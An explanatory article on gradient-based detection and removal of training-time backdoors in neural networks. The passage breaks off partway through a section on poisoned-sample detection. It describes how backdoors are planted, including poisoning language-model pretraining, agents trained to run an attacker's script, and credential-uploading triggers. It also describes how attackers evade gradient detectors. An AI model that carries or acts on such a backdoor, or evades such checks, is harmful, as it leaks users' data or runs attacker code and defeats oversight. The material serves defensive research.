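# Finding and Removing Training-Time Backdoors in Neural Networks with Gradient Methods

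## What is a training-time backdoor, and what does a defender see of it?

A training-time backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule that a neural network has learned from tampered data or a tampered training process. When the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger, the network produces an output the attacker chose, called the target. On other inputs it behaves normally. The trigger can be a small patch in a photograph, a colour filter, a phrase or a topic, and the target can be a wrong label, a fixed sentence or a piece of insecure code. Researchers first built backdoors into image classifiers in 2017, and have since built them into language models and agents (language models that run commands on a computer).

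Such rules are hard to find because a network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can read a rule directly from them. Many methods for finding and removing backdoors therefore use gradients, the same derivatives that training uses to adjust the weights.

### The conditional rule

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. Write P(y | x) for the probability that the model answers input x with output y. A model with a backdoor for the trigger T then has two modes:

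P(y | x) = A(y | x) if x contains T

P(y | x) = B(y | x) if it does not

Here B is the model's baseline behaviour and A is the behaviour the attacker wants, which is typically malicious.

The running example is a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, including cat, ship and truck. The attacker has chosen a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the lower right corner as the trigger and "truck" as the target. The classifier labels a photograph of a cat as "cat", but labels it as "truck" when the white square is added. It also labels a ship with the square as "truck". On photographs without the square, it is right 94% of the time, about as often as a classifier without a backdoor.

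Real backdoors don't always fit the definition exactly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US research programme TrojAI, describes image triggers that work only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour. Other triggers tint the whole picture, like a photo filter. Models also react to inexact triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues kept random subsets of the tokens (word pieces) in a five-token trigger, and in the smallest model they tested, a single token set off the backdoor roughly half the time. An approximate trigger may therefore be enough for a defender to expose the backdoor.

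### How backdoors get in

The idea goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it only if it reaches a set accuracy on a private validation set. The attacker has to pass that test and still get the chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. To do this, the attacker copies some of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies, changes their labels, and trains on the mixture. Training looks for weights that minimise the total error over clean and poisoned examples, and a network with spare capacity can fit both.

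Gu and colleagues first tested a setup close to the running example, with ten classes of handwritten digits and one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 pairs of a source digit and a target digit. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, too little for validation to reveal the attack, while the networks gave the attacker's label on at least 99.91% of triggered images. They also trained a traffic-sign detector on signs with a yellow square, then stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. The detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In another sign detector, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present, an early hint that a defender might be able to locate a backdoor inside a network and remove it.

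An attacker can publish a tampered checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights) without waiting for a customer to request a model. Reese and colleagues consider someone who downloads a popular open model, trains a backdoor into it and uploads the result under a similar name. Users often retrain such models, but this does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a poisoned US traffic sign network on clean Swedish signs, it reached 74.9% accuracy on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A network without the backdoor lost far less accuracy when shown the same trigger.

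An attacker can also plant poisoned documents on the public web, where developers collect text for pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model. Earlier work assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of this text, say 0.1%, which is impractical for a large model. To test that assumption, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. One hundred such documents were too few to implant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter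 model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

To get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus, an attacker must alter more than 250 web pages, because developers filter what they collect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that poison planted in web comments has about a 0.13% chance per page of surviving. They estimated that an attacker would have to alter between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

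The figure of 250 documents does not hold for all backdoors. The backdoor Souly and colleagues tested makes a model output gibberish, which is easy to learn, and they did not check whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by poisoning only the pretraining text, training the models into command-line agents on clean data, and checking whether the agents would issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. With about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of the corpus) and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest agent (4 billion parameters) issued the command on 92.7% of prompts, counting a prompt if at least one of 32 tries succeeded. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the rate was only 10.5%, and a single training run with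 2,500 poisoned documents for the same trigger gave 1.4%. A backdoor can therefore survive clean training, but a reliable one of this kind seems to need far more than 250 poisoned documents.

The last route is the fine-tuning set, the smaller collection of examples that developers use to adapt a trained model. Here too, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples determines whether the attack succeeds, even when they raised the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used 161 fine-tuning runs to try to plant a rule that makes an agent upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the rule, and success became common from about 1,000. They also found that clean data helps the attacker by making the backdoor less likely to fire without its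 trigger, which could expose it. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 fired on no more than 2% of inputs without the trigger, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones.

### Three things that resemble a backdoor

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it. The attacker finds the alteration after training, on a network that nobody tampered with. Gu and colleagues call such inputs bugs in non-malicious models. Adversarial examples arise differently from backdoors but can look the same in behaviour, since some adversarial patterns work on almost any image, much as the white square does. Reese and colleagues report that confusion between the two was a problem for detection throughout TrojAI, as was ordinary misclassification by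 badly trained networks. A defender who finds a patch that makes a network label every image "truck" still needs further evidence that somebody planted that behaviour.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. It exploits gaps in the safety training of an untampered model. A backdoor can have the same effect. Souly and colleagues planted one by fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase followed them, and the phrase worked only because of that fine-tuning.

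A backdoor differs from the more familiar problem of malware in a model file. A downloaded model consists of weights and code, and as Microsoft explains in its account of backdoor scanning, an attacker can hide malicious code in the files that runs as soon as the model is loaded. Ordinary malware scanners are the first line of defence against such code, but they don't help against a backdoor, because it consists of weights that look like any other weights. Even the agents of Hu and colleagues contained no malicious program. They had learned to write a command that the software around them would run.

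### What the defender holds

Ordinary testing reveals almost nothing about a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. The finished agents never issued the attacker's command on a test set of ordinary shell requests. The other methods a defender can try depend on what they have access to.

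People who use a model over the internet see only its outputs. They can monitor what an agent does, as Pallakonda and colleagues did with a filter that checks each command before it runs, but they cannot compute gradients. Someone who has downloaded the model can run the network, differentiate it, or look for odd statistics in its weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the defender has only the model files and does not know the trigger, the target, or any prompts that set the backdoor off.

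A few clean inputs, say a hundred correctly labelled photographs, greatly help a defender who has the weights to repair the model, because they provide some way to check that normal behaviour survives. TrojAI's rules for testing repairs allowed evaluators to give defenders clean or poisoned examples, labelled or not, or none at all. An organisation that trained the model and kept the training data is in the strongest position, since it can search the data for the poison directly. Many organisations get their models from elsewhere and never see the training data, so TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models.

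### Three uses of the gradient

Training needs a loss, a single number that is small when the network's output is close to the wanted answer and large when it is far off. The derivative of the loss with respect to one weight gives the change in the loss per unit change in that weight, with everything else fixed. If the derivative is −0.5, raising the weight by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.005. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the weights, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step against its derivative, and repeats:

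new weight = old weight − step size × derivative

Nothing limits this procedure to weights. It works for any number on which the loss depends smoothly, and defenders make use of that.

To rebuild a trigger, the defender holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the *input*. Suppose the defender suspects that the trigger makes the network answer "truck". The defender takes photographs of other things, defines a loss that is small when the network answers "truck", and computes the derivative of that loss for every pixel. Adjusting the pixels against this gradient makes the network more likely to answer "truck". If the defender applies the same change to all the photographs and keeps it small, the white square may emerge, or another pattern with the same effect. Reese and colleagues note that this works well for image networks because they are differentiable all the way back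 to the pixels. Text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts.

To spot poison in the training data, the defender computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights separately for each training example, rather than averaging over a batch as ordinary training does. Each gradient has one entry per weight and describes how that example would change the network. An image of a cat with a white square and the label "truck" would change the weights that connect the square to the label. The defender hopes that the gradients of a few hundred such examples will point in much the same direction, and that those of clean cat and truck images will not.

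To locate the backdoor, the defender multiplies each neuron's output by a *mask*, which starts at 1, and differentiates the loss with respect to the masks. Each derivative estimates how much the loss would change if the defender slightly reduced that neuron's output. A neuron that strongly affects the loss on photographs with the suspected trigger, but barely affects it on clean ones, is a candidate for removal. Some methods instead make small changes to the weights, using the gradient to find changes that expose or weaken the backdoor.

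### Measuring the attack, the detector and the repair

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the target. In the running example, we would leave real trucks out of the count, since the network calls them trucks anyway. Hu and colleagues report a rate of 92.7%, but they allow 32 tries per prompt, reasoning that an attacker needs only one success, so their figure is not comparable with a rate from single tries.

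Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly. The false trigger rate is the share of trigger-free inputs on which the model still produces the target. One model poisoned by Pallakonda and colleagues had an ASR of 99.6% and a false trigger rate of 0.3%. They call the second measure a false positive rate, but that term is better kept for detection, where it means the share of clean models that a detector wrongly flags. Souly and colleagues add a stricter check by testing the model on strings that are similar but not identical to the trigger.

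A detector usually gives each model a suspicion score. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. If two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. TrojAI adopted this measure after first using one that penalized confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent their time adjusting probabilities. However, ROC-AUC does not provide a threshold for rejecting a model, which a defender with only one model needs.

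For repairs, TrojAI used fidelity, the fraction of the ASR that the repair removed multiplied by the fraction of clean accuracy that it kept:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

Suppose a repair of the photograph classifier lowers the ASR from 98% to 4% and clean accuracy from 94% to 91%. The first factor is (0.98 − 0.04) / 0.98 = 0.959, the second is 0.91 / 0.94 = 0.968, and their product, the fidelity, is 0.93. For language models, TrojAI replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

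Fidelity is best read alongside its two parts, because the classifier's owner might well prefer one repair to another with the same score. A repair that removed the backdoor entirely but cut accuracy to 87.3%, for example, would also score 0.93. Calculating fidelity also requires measuring the ASR. TrojAI's evaluators could do this because they had planted the triggers. A defender outside such a test has to reconstruct a trigger first, and can then measure only how well the repair works against the reconstruction.

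## How do gradients reconstruct a hidden trigger?

Gradient descent on the pixels can change almost any photograph so that a classifier labels it a truck, whether or not the classifier has a backdoor. A much smaller change is enough in a backdoored classifier, and the oldest method for reconstructing triggers measures this difference in size.

### A mask and a pattern for every class

Bolun Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a possible trigger with two arrays the size of the image. The pattern d holds a colour for each pixel. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern covers the original. Stamping the trigger on an image x gives

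x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · d

where the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, 1 replaces it, and 0.5 mixes the two equally. For the white square in the running example, m is 1 on nine pixels and 0 everywhere else, and d is white on those nine. Real patches are all-or-nothing, but the values in between allow the defender to differentiate with respect to the mask.

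For each class t that might be the target, the defender looks for the m and d that minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

averaged over clean images of the other classes. Here f(x′) is the network's output, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to class t. The mask size |m| is the sum of all the mask values, and λ sets how heavily size counts. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up in class t.

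If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to one pixel of x′, then by the chain rule the derivative of the whole expression with respect to the mask at that pixel is g · (d − x) + λ, averaged over the images. Gradient descent therefore raises the mask only where moving the pixel towards the pattern's colour lowers the loss by more than λ per unit of mask. Everywhere else the mask shrinks towards 0. The derivative with respect to the pattern is g · m, so the pattern's colour changes only where the mask is above 0.

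The defender runs this search once for each of the ten classes. In a clean classifier, a mask must cover a good part of each picture to make cats, ships and everything else register as trucks. In the backdoored classifier, the smallest mask that does this covers at most nine pixels, the size of the attacker's trigger. The other nine classes have no such trigger, so they still need large masks.

### The outlier test

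A mask size means little by itself, because it depends on the network and the size of the images. Wang and colleagues compare the classes of one model with each other instead. Suppose the searches end with masks of size 88, 92, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108 and 112 for nine of the classes, and 22 for "truck". (Gradient descent doesn't always find the smallest solution, so 22 is plausible even for a nine-pixel trigger.)

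The median of the ten sizes is 99. Their distances from it are 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 77. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 6.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation for normally distributed data, which gives 9.64. The anomaly index of "truck" is its distance from the median divided by this number, or 77 / 9.64 = 8.0. A mask is suspicious if its index exceeds 2 and it is smaller than the median. The next smallest mask, 88, has an index of 1.1.

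An ordinary mean and standard deviation would work less well because the outlier distorts both. "Truck" would be only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, and with ten values, no outlier can be more than about 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is.

The test assumes that most classes have no backdoor. If the attacker had given most classes a small trigger each, small masks would be normal and none would stand out. The test also needs enough classes to compare. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) suggests that Neural Cleanse therefore works better on models with many classes.

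Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. Four of the backdoored networks recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and their trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognisers from an earlier attack, with triggers that covered 7% of the image and were designed to activate particular neurons. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six backdoored networks and below 2 for all the clean ones. But in a face recogniser with 1,283 people, the test flagged 23 harmless classes along with the real target.

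The reconstructed triggers differed from the originals. Those for the white squares appeared in the correct corner but were smaller, with 12 pixels instead of 16 for digits and 171 instead of 576 for one of the face recognisers. Those for the two networks from the earlier attack appeared in a different place, with masks measuring 311 and 574, compared with about 3,500 for the originals. Every reconstruction still had an attack success rate above 97.5% and activated the same neurons near the output as the real trigger. The defender therefore gets a working trigger, which is enough to locate the backdoor and start repairing the network, but may not learn what the attacker's trigger looks like.

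### Why there is a slope to follow

This search might not succeed, because gradient descent needs a loss that falls gradually on the way to the trigger. Suppose the photograph classifier gives "truck" a probability of 2% on a picture of a cat, 5% when a faint grey square appears in the corner, 40% when the square is brighter, and 98% when it is white. The loss then falls from 3.9 to 3.0, 0.9 and 0.02, and following the gradient leads towards the white square. If the classifier responded only to nine perfectly white pixels, the probability would stay at 2% until all nine were white. Until then the loss would be flat, and the gradient would carry no information about where the trigger is.

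Backdoors learned from poisoned data usually behave in the first way. Reese and colleagues report that a backdoored model's output tends to change slowly around triggered inputs, which makes the trigger easy to find with gradients. The attacker has no particular reason to teach the model the trigger's exact limits, so training leaves a wide region of near misses that also activate the backdoor. They also argue that when more near misses work, the model differs from a clean one on more inputs, which makes the backdoor easier to detect.

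An attacker who knows this can remove the slope. One TrojAI team did so with GRASP, a training technique that changes how the model responds to inputs near triggered ones. According to Reese and colleagues, GRASP evaded gradient-based detection without weakening the attack. Attackers can also train the model on inputs with patterns that almost match the trigger, correctly labeled, so that only the exact pattern works. An inversion method that finds only an approximate patch will then miss the backdoor.

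Defenders can also change the gradient by smoothing the classifier. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) builds a smoothed version of the suspect classifier, then changes an image until the smoothed version assigns it to the target class. The method needs no mask, and a single clean image can be enough to reveal the trigger.

### Triggers that no patch can imitate

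Neural Cleanse can only find triggers that fit its formula, which assumes a fixed pattern in a fixed place on a small part of the image. A photo filter doesn't fit because it changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the pixel's original colour. The WaNet attack warps the whole image slightly, so the change at each pixel depends on the neighbouring pixels. An input-aware attack uses a generator to make a different pattern for each image. BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels. No single mask m and pattern d can reproduce any of these triggers, and the penalty on mask size discourages changes that cover the whole image.

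Neural Cleanse is much less accurate when the trigger is not a patch. In *UNICORN*, Zhenting Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks for each of three kinds of trigger. Neural Cleanse classified 95% of the networks correctly when the trigger was a patch, 67.5% when it was a warp and 52.5% when it was a filter. Half of the networks were clean, so a detector that called every network clean would score 50%.

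*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, moved part of the search from the pixels to the inside of the network. It splits the classifier at its last convolutional layer. The front part, A, turns an image into a list of neuron activations, called features, and the back part, B, turns the features into a class. In backdoored networks, triggered images produced nearly the same values on a small group of neurons, whatever else was in the picture. This held whether the trigger was a patch, a filter or a warp. It makes sense because B can reliably output the target class only if A produces much the same values for the trigger every time.

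The resulting method, FeatureRE, searches for a mask m over the neurons and, at the same time, trains a small image-to-image network F to add the trigger to a picture. If t is the average activation that F's pictures produce on the masked neurons, the search minimises

loss(target, B((1 − m) · A(x) + m · t))

which is the Neural Cleanse formula applied to features. Pixel values have natural limits but features don't, so the method adds three constraints. F may change a picture only slightly, the masked neurons must take nearly the same values on all of F's pictures, and the mask may cover at most 5% of the features. If the reconstructed features produce the target on more than 80% of images, FeatureRE reports a backdoor.

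Its developers tested it on digit, traffic-sign and photograph classifiers with patches, filters, warps and input-aware triggers, using 10 or 20 backdoored networks and as many clean ones for each combination. Average detection accuracy was 93%, compared with 70% for K-Arm, a faster relative of Neural Cleanse described below. Acting as attackers, they also trained networks to mix the trigger's features with ordinary ones, which reduced detection accuracy to 65%. The networks' clean accuracy also dropped, from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a buyer with a validation set might notice.

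UNICORN keeps the mask and pattern but applies them after a transformation φ, and then transforms the result back:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · d)

A filter or a warp looks complicated in pixels but may be a small fixed pattern in another representation of the image. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula reduces to Neural Cleanse. The defender doesn't know the right φ, so the search trains two neural networks to learn φ and its inverse while it optimizes m and d.

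Such a flexible search could easily find changes unrelated to the backdoor. UNICORN therefore requires that the altered picture still looks like the original, and that the features the trigger activates produce the target whatever the other features are. To check that real backdoors behave this way, Wang and colleagues kept the trigger's features in one network and replaced the rest with those of random clean images. The network still gave the target 95.3% of the time. Dropping this requirement from the search cut the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers from 94% to 65% on one type of network.

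UNICORN's reconstructed triggers had an average success rate of 95.6% across eight attacks and nine network designs. In the detection test, UNICORN correctly classified 95% of the networks for patches, 97.5% for filters and 92.5% for warps. It matched Neural Cleanse on patches and did far better on the other two, but takes about 2.7 times as long.

### Starting from the clean features

All of these methods have to guess the target class and try to describe the backdoor's features without having seen a triggered image. What the defender does have is clean images. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, therefore start by finding the features that matter for clean images and treat the rest as suspect. Their method, BTI-DBF, again splits the network into A and B and first looks for a mask over the features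 that minimises

loss(y, B(m · A(x))) − loss(y, B((1 − m) · A(x)))

where y is the correct label. The first term is small if the features inside the mask are enough to classify clean images. The second term enters with a minus sign, so it rewards a mask that leaves nothing useful outside.

The second step trains a generator G that alters pictures. It minimises

|(A(x) − A(G(x))) · m| − |(A(x) − A(G(x))) · (1 − m)|

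subject to a limit on how far G may change the picture. In other words, G has to leave the clean features alone and disturb the others as much as possible. Neither step mentions a target class. The defender runs the altered pictures through the network, and the most common answer is the suspected target. One search takes about 60 seconds, less than a twentieth of the time UNICORN needed in the same comparison.

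For each attack, Xu and colleagues trained ten backdoored networks, each with ten classes and a different target class, and ran every method five times on each network. The table shows the percentage of the 50 trials in which a method identified the correct target. Guessing would be correct about 10% of the time.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
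| Faint overlay on the whole image | 100 | 92 | 96 | 100 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 16 | 18 | 86 | 100 |
| Different pattern for each image | 18 | 22 | 18 | 100 |
| Fewer colour levels (BppAttack) | 16 | 16 | 34 | 98 |

FeatureRE's results are surprising because its developers had detected 18 of 20 warp backdoors and 19 of 20 input-aware ones on the same kind of network and the same photographs. The developers counted a success if they found a working trigger for any class, while Xu and colleagues required the right class. That difference may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, and the gap is a good reason not to rely on accuracy figures that come only from a method's developers.

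The same caution applies to BTI-DBF. All the networks in the table had backdoors, so the figures don't show how the method would behave on a clean network, which will also have a most common answer. Later work found problems in both steps. *BAN* (2024) points out that the first formula doesn't keep the mask small. Opening the mask further improves classification inside it and leaves less outside, so the search can end with a mask of all ones and no suspect features left. Constraining the mask fixed this in *BAN*'s tests.

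*REFINE* (2025) examined the reconstructed triggers. BTI-DBF recovered a patch well, but for a faint overlay on the whole image it produced a pattern quite unlike the real one, and a filter trained to remove that pattern left the real trigger largely intact. Yet the table shows that BTI-DBF identifies the correct target for such overlays every time. Finding the target is evidently easier than reconstructing the trigger, and a repair that relies on the reconstruction needs both the correct target and an accurate trigger.

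### Cutting the number of searches

Neural Cleanse needs one search per class, which is manageable for ten classes. It took 5.2 hours for the face recogniser with 1,283 people, at 14.6 seconds per class. Many backdoors affect only one source class, so that cats are misclassified as trucks, for instance, but ships are still classified correctly. To find these, the defender has to search every pair of source and target classes, which means 90 pairs for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand.

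Stopping all the searches early and continuing only the most promising saves time, but it can discard the real target. Bolun Wang and colleagues cut the time for the face recogniser to 1.3 hours this way. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a TrojAI model whose target still had one of the larger masks after ten steps, so early selection discarded it. Across the first four TrojAI rounds, early selection classified only 58% of models correctly.

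ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), a method from 2019, searches over neurons instead of classes. It raises the activation of one neuron at a time on clean images and checks whether the model then puts them all in the same class. If it does, the neuron may be part of a backdoor, and ABS uses gradient descent to search for an input pattern that activates it. ABS has the same problem of choosing too early. In one backdoored model that Shen and colleagues examined, ABS ranked the neuron that carried the backdoor 134th and followed up only the first ten. Its average accuracy on the four rounds was 69%.

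Shen and colleagues' own method, K-Arm, never makes a final choice among the candidates. It is named after the problem of a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays on K slot machines ("one-armed bandits") between trying new machines and returning to the one that has paid best. Each arm is a candidate target, or a pair of source and target. K-Arm first gives every arm two short rounds of optimisation. After that, it picks an arm at random in 30% of rounds and otherwise continues with the arm that has the best score, which combines how fast the mask has been shrinking with how small it is. The masks of clean classes tend to stop shrinking after a while, and a real target that started badly can then overtake them.

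Two additions make the method practical. The first narrows the list of possible target classes. Poisoned training often biases a network slightly towards the target class even without the trigger, so K-Arm drops classes that rarely rank high on clean images. On networks with 1,000 classes, this left about 20 candidates. The second deals with classes that resemble each other. A small patch of dog-like features may make a clean network classify cats as dogs, but a similarly small patch will usually make it classify dogs as cats. A backdoor normally works in only one direction, so K-Arm searches for a trigger in both directions and compares the mask sizes.

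With both additions, K-Arm correctly classified 89% to 91% of the models in TrojAI's second, third and fourth rounds, taking about three to six minutes per model, while Neural Cleanse needed more than eight hours. Without the two-way search, accuracy was 75% to 80%, so resemblance between classes had been a major source of error. These figures exclude models with filter triggers, which K-Arm's mask cannot represent any better than Neural Cleanse's can. In about one in ten backdoored models, the real target never produced the smallest mask, however long the search ran.

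Object detectors, which draw a labeled box around each object in a scene, give the defender even more possibilities to search. Besides the target, the defender has to guess which object the trigger affects, where the trigger sits in the scene and which of the many candidate boxes it changes. Reese and colleagues report that scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours per model on average, while the competition allowed ten minutes.

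ODSCAN, which solved this problem, first uses a few clean images to pick the most likely pairs of source and target classes. It places a trial patch near an object and optimises it for a few steps to turn every box into the target class. It then continues with only the boxes whose confidence in the target class has risen most. It also restricts the patch to polygons, using a formula that lets gradient descent adjust the shape. This helps with detectors that respond only to a precise patch.

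On 594 object detectors, 290 of them backdoored, ODSCAN reached an average accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.61 for six methods adapted from image classification. It took a few hundred seconds per model. The patches it found for real backdoors often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, and it could also find patches in clean detectors that worked more than half the time. ODSCAN therefore uses the confidence of individual boxes as well as the success rate to decide whether a model is backdoored.

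### Attribution: which pixels decided the answer?

Gradients can also help a defender without searching for a trigger. Attribution methods use them to estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a particular output. If a classifier labels a photograph of a cat as a truck, and nearly all the attribution falls on nine pixels in the corner, the defender has good reason to suspect that those pixels are the trigger.

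The simplest version multiplies each input value by its derivative:

attribution = x · ∇L(y, f(x))

Here L is the loss for the answer y, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the pixel went from black (0) to its current value, assuming the derivative stays constant.

It often doesn't. Suppose the loss for "truck" falls from 4 to 0.02 as the square brightens from black to mid-grey, and then stays at 0.02 up to full white. At full white the derivative is close to 0, so the formula gives the square almost no credit for an answer that depends entirely on it. Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a chosen baseline input b and adding up the derivatives on the way to x:

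attribution = (x − b) · ∫₀¹ ∇L(y, f(b + α(x − b))) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image changes from the baseline to the actual input. In the example, with the rest of the picture held fixed, the square's attribution is now the full drop of 3.98. In general, the pixel attributions add up to the difference in loss between the input and the baseline.

The result depends heavily on the choice of b. A white square can receive a large attribution with a black baseline, but with a white baseline x − b is 0 on the square, so its attribution is 0 even if it alone decides the answer. A black trigger likewise gets an attribution of 0 with a black baseline. An average image, another common choice, gives different attributions again. A defender who doesn't know what the trigger looks like can't be sure that any one baseline will reveal it, so it helps to try several.

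One TrojAI team judged whole models by computing attributions for many networks known to be clean or backdoored, then training a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. Reese and colleagues report that this reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.99 on networks that detect malware in PDF files. Results on images were less consistent. In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, a detector based on integrated gradients scored 0.95 on simple digit classifiers, then 0.89, 0.75 and 0.72 on the first three TrojAI rounds, as the networks and triggers became more varied. Such a detector also needs example models to train on, while trigger inversion can work without them.

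Attribution can also check single inputs while a model is in use. *MISA* (2021) flags an input whose attributions look unlike those of clean inputs, then copies its most influential features into clean images. If the model gives those images the same label as the flagged input, the features probably contain a trigger. Reese and colleagues caution that attribution may not work on models that detect or outline objects in images, because their triggers usually don't stand out clearly in the attributions.

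## How do gradients pick out the poisoned training examples?

A defender who trained the model and kept the training data can look for the source of the backdoor in that data. The defender doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger, because the poisoned examples already contain it, and only has to distinguish these examples from the clean ones.

### One gradient per example

The gradient of a single training example, with its signs reversed, gives the direction in which that example alone would move the weights. Suppose only two weights in the photograph classifier affect the answer "truck". One responds to the brightness of the lower right corner, and the other responds to wheels. The table shows how each of five images labelled "truck" would change these two weights. It also gives the angle between each change and the change a trusted truck image would make, which affects only the wheel weight.

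| Image labelled "truck" | Corner weight | Wheel weight | Angle to trusted truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.1 | 0.5 | 11° |
| Truck, dark corner | −0.1 | 0.4 | 14° |
| Truck, bright corner | 0.2 | 0.6 | 18° |
| Cat with white square | 0.9 | 0.1 | 84° |
| Ship with white square | 0.8 | 0.2 | 76° |

Poisoned pictures of a cat and a ship change the network's weights in nearly the same direction, because the white square is the only thing in either picture that predicts the label. In a real network with millions of weights, the gradients of poisoned examples differ in many ways, but they still share a large component that strengthens the shortcut from the trigger to the target label.

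### Fast learning as a warning sign

A network quickly learns a shortcut that works for thousands of images, and an early defence relied on this. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, with nine attacks. For six of them, the average loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data, while the loss on clean images fell steadily.

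Discarding the images with the lowest loss is not enough, because the network soon learns many clean images too. In a test with a patch trigger, Li and colleagues picked the 1% of images with the lowest loss after 20 passes, and only 26% of them were poisoned. They therefore changed the loss of each image to

sign(loss − 0.5) · loss

Training proceeds as usual while the loss is above 0.5. When the loss falls below 0.5, meaning the network gives the correct label a probability of more than 61%, the gradient's sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. The loss on clean images stays near the threshold, while the loss on poisoned images falls much faster and drops below it. With this change, every image in the selected 1% was poisoned.

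That still leaves 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned images in the training set. When Li and colleagues removed the selected 500 and trained a new network on the rest, the ASR was still 100%. Their method uses the 500 to unlearn the backdoor instead. After 60 more passes over all the data, it spends the last 20 passes minimising

average loss on the other images − average loss on the selected images

The minus sign turns gradient descent into gradient ascent on the selected images, which breaks the link between the white square and "truck". The patch's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 3%. Across ten attacks, the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. The method was less effective against an overlay on the whole image (16%) and a trigger that varies between images (18%).

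Later tests showed that networks don't learn every backdoor quickly. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, used the low-loss filter to flag 10% of the CIFAR-10 images. It caught 90% of the poisoned images when the trigger was a patch, but only 19% with WaNet's warp and 0.2% with the input-aware attack. Networks need more passes to learn a trigger that changes from image to image, so their loss on those images doesn't drop early. In the input-aware case, fewer than ten of the 5,000 flagged images were poisoned, so gradient ascent on them would mostly make the network forget clean images.

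### The gradient circular distribution

Yuan and colleagues' own method compares the directions of gradients rather than the size of the loss. For each image, the defender computes the gradient of the labelled class's score with respect to the activations in one layer, not the network's weights, and averages it over the positions in the image. This gives one number per channel (the output of one feature detector), typically a few hundred in all.

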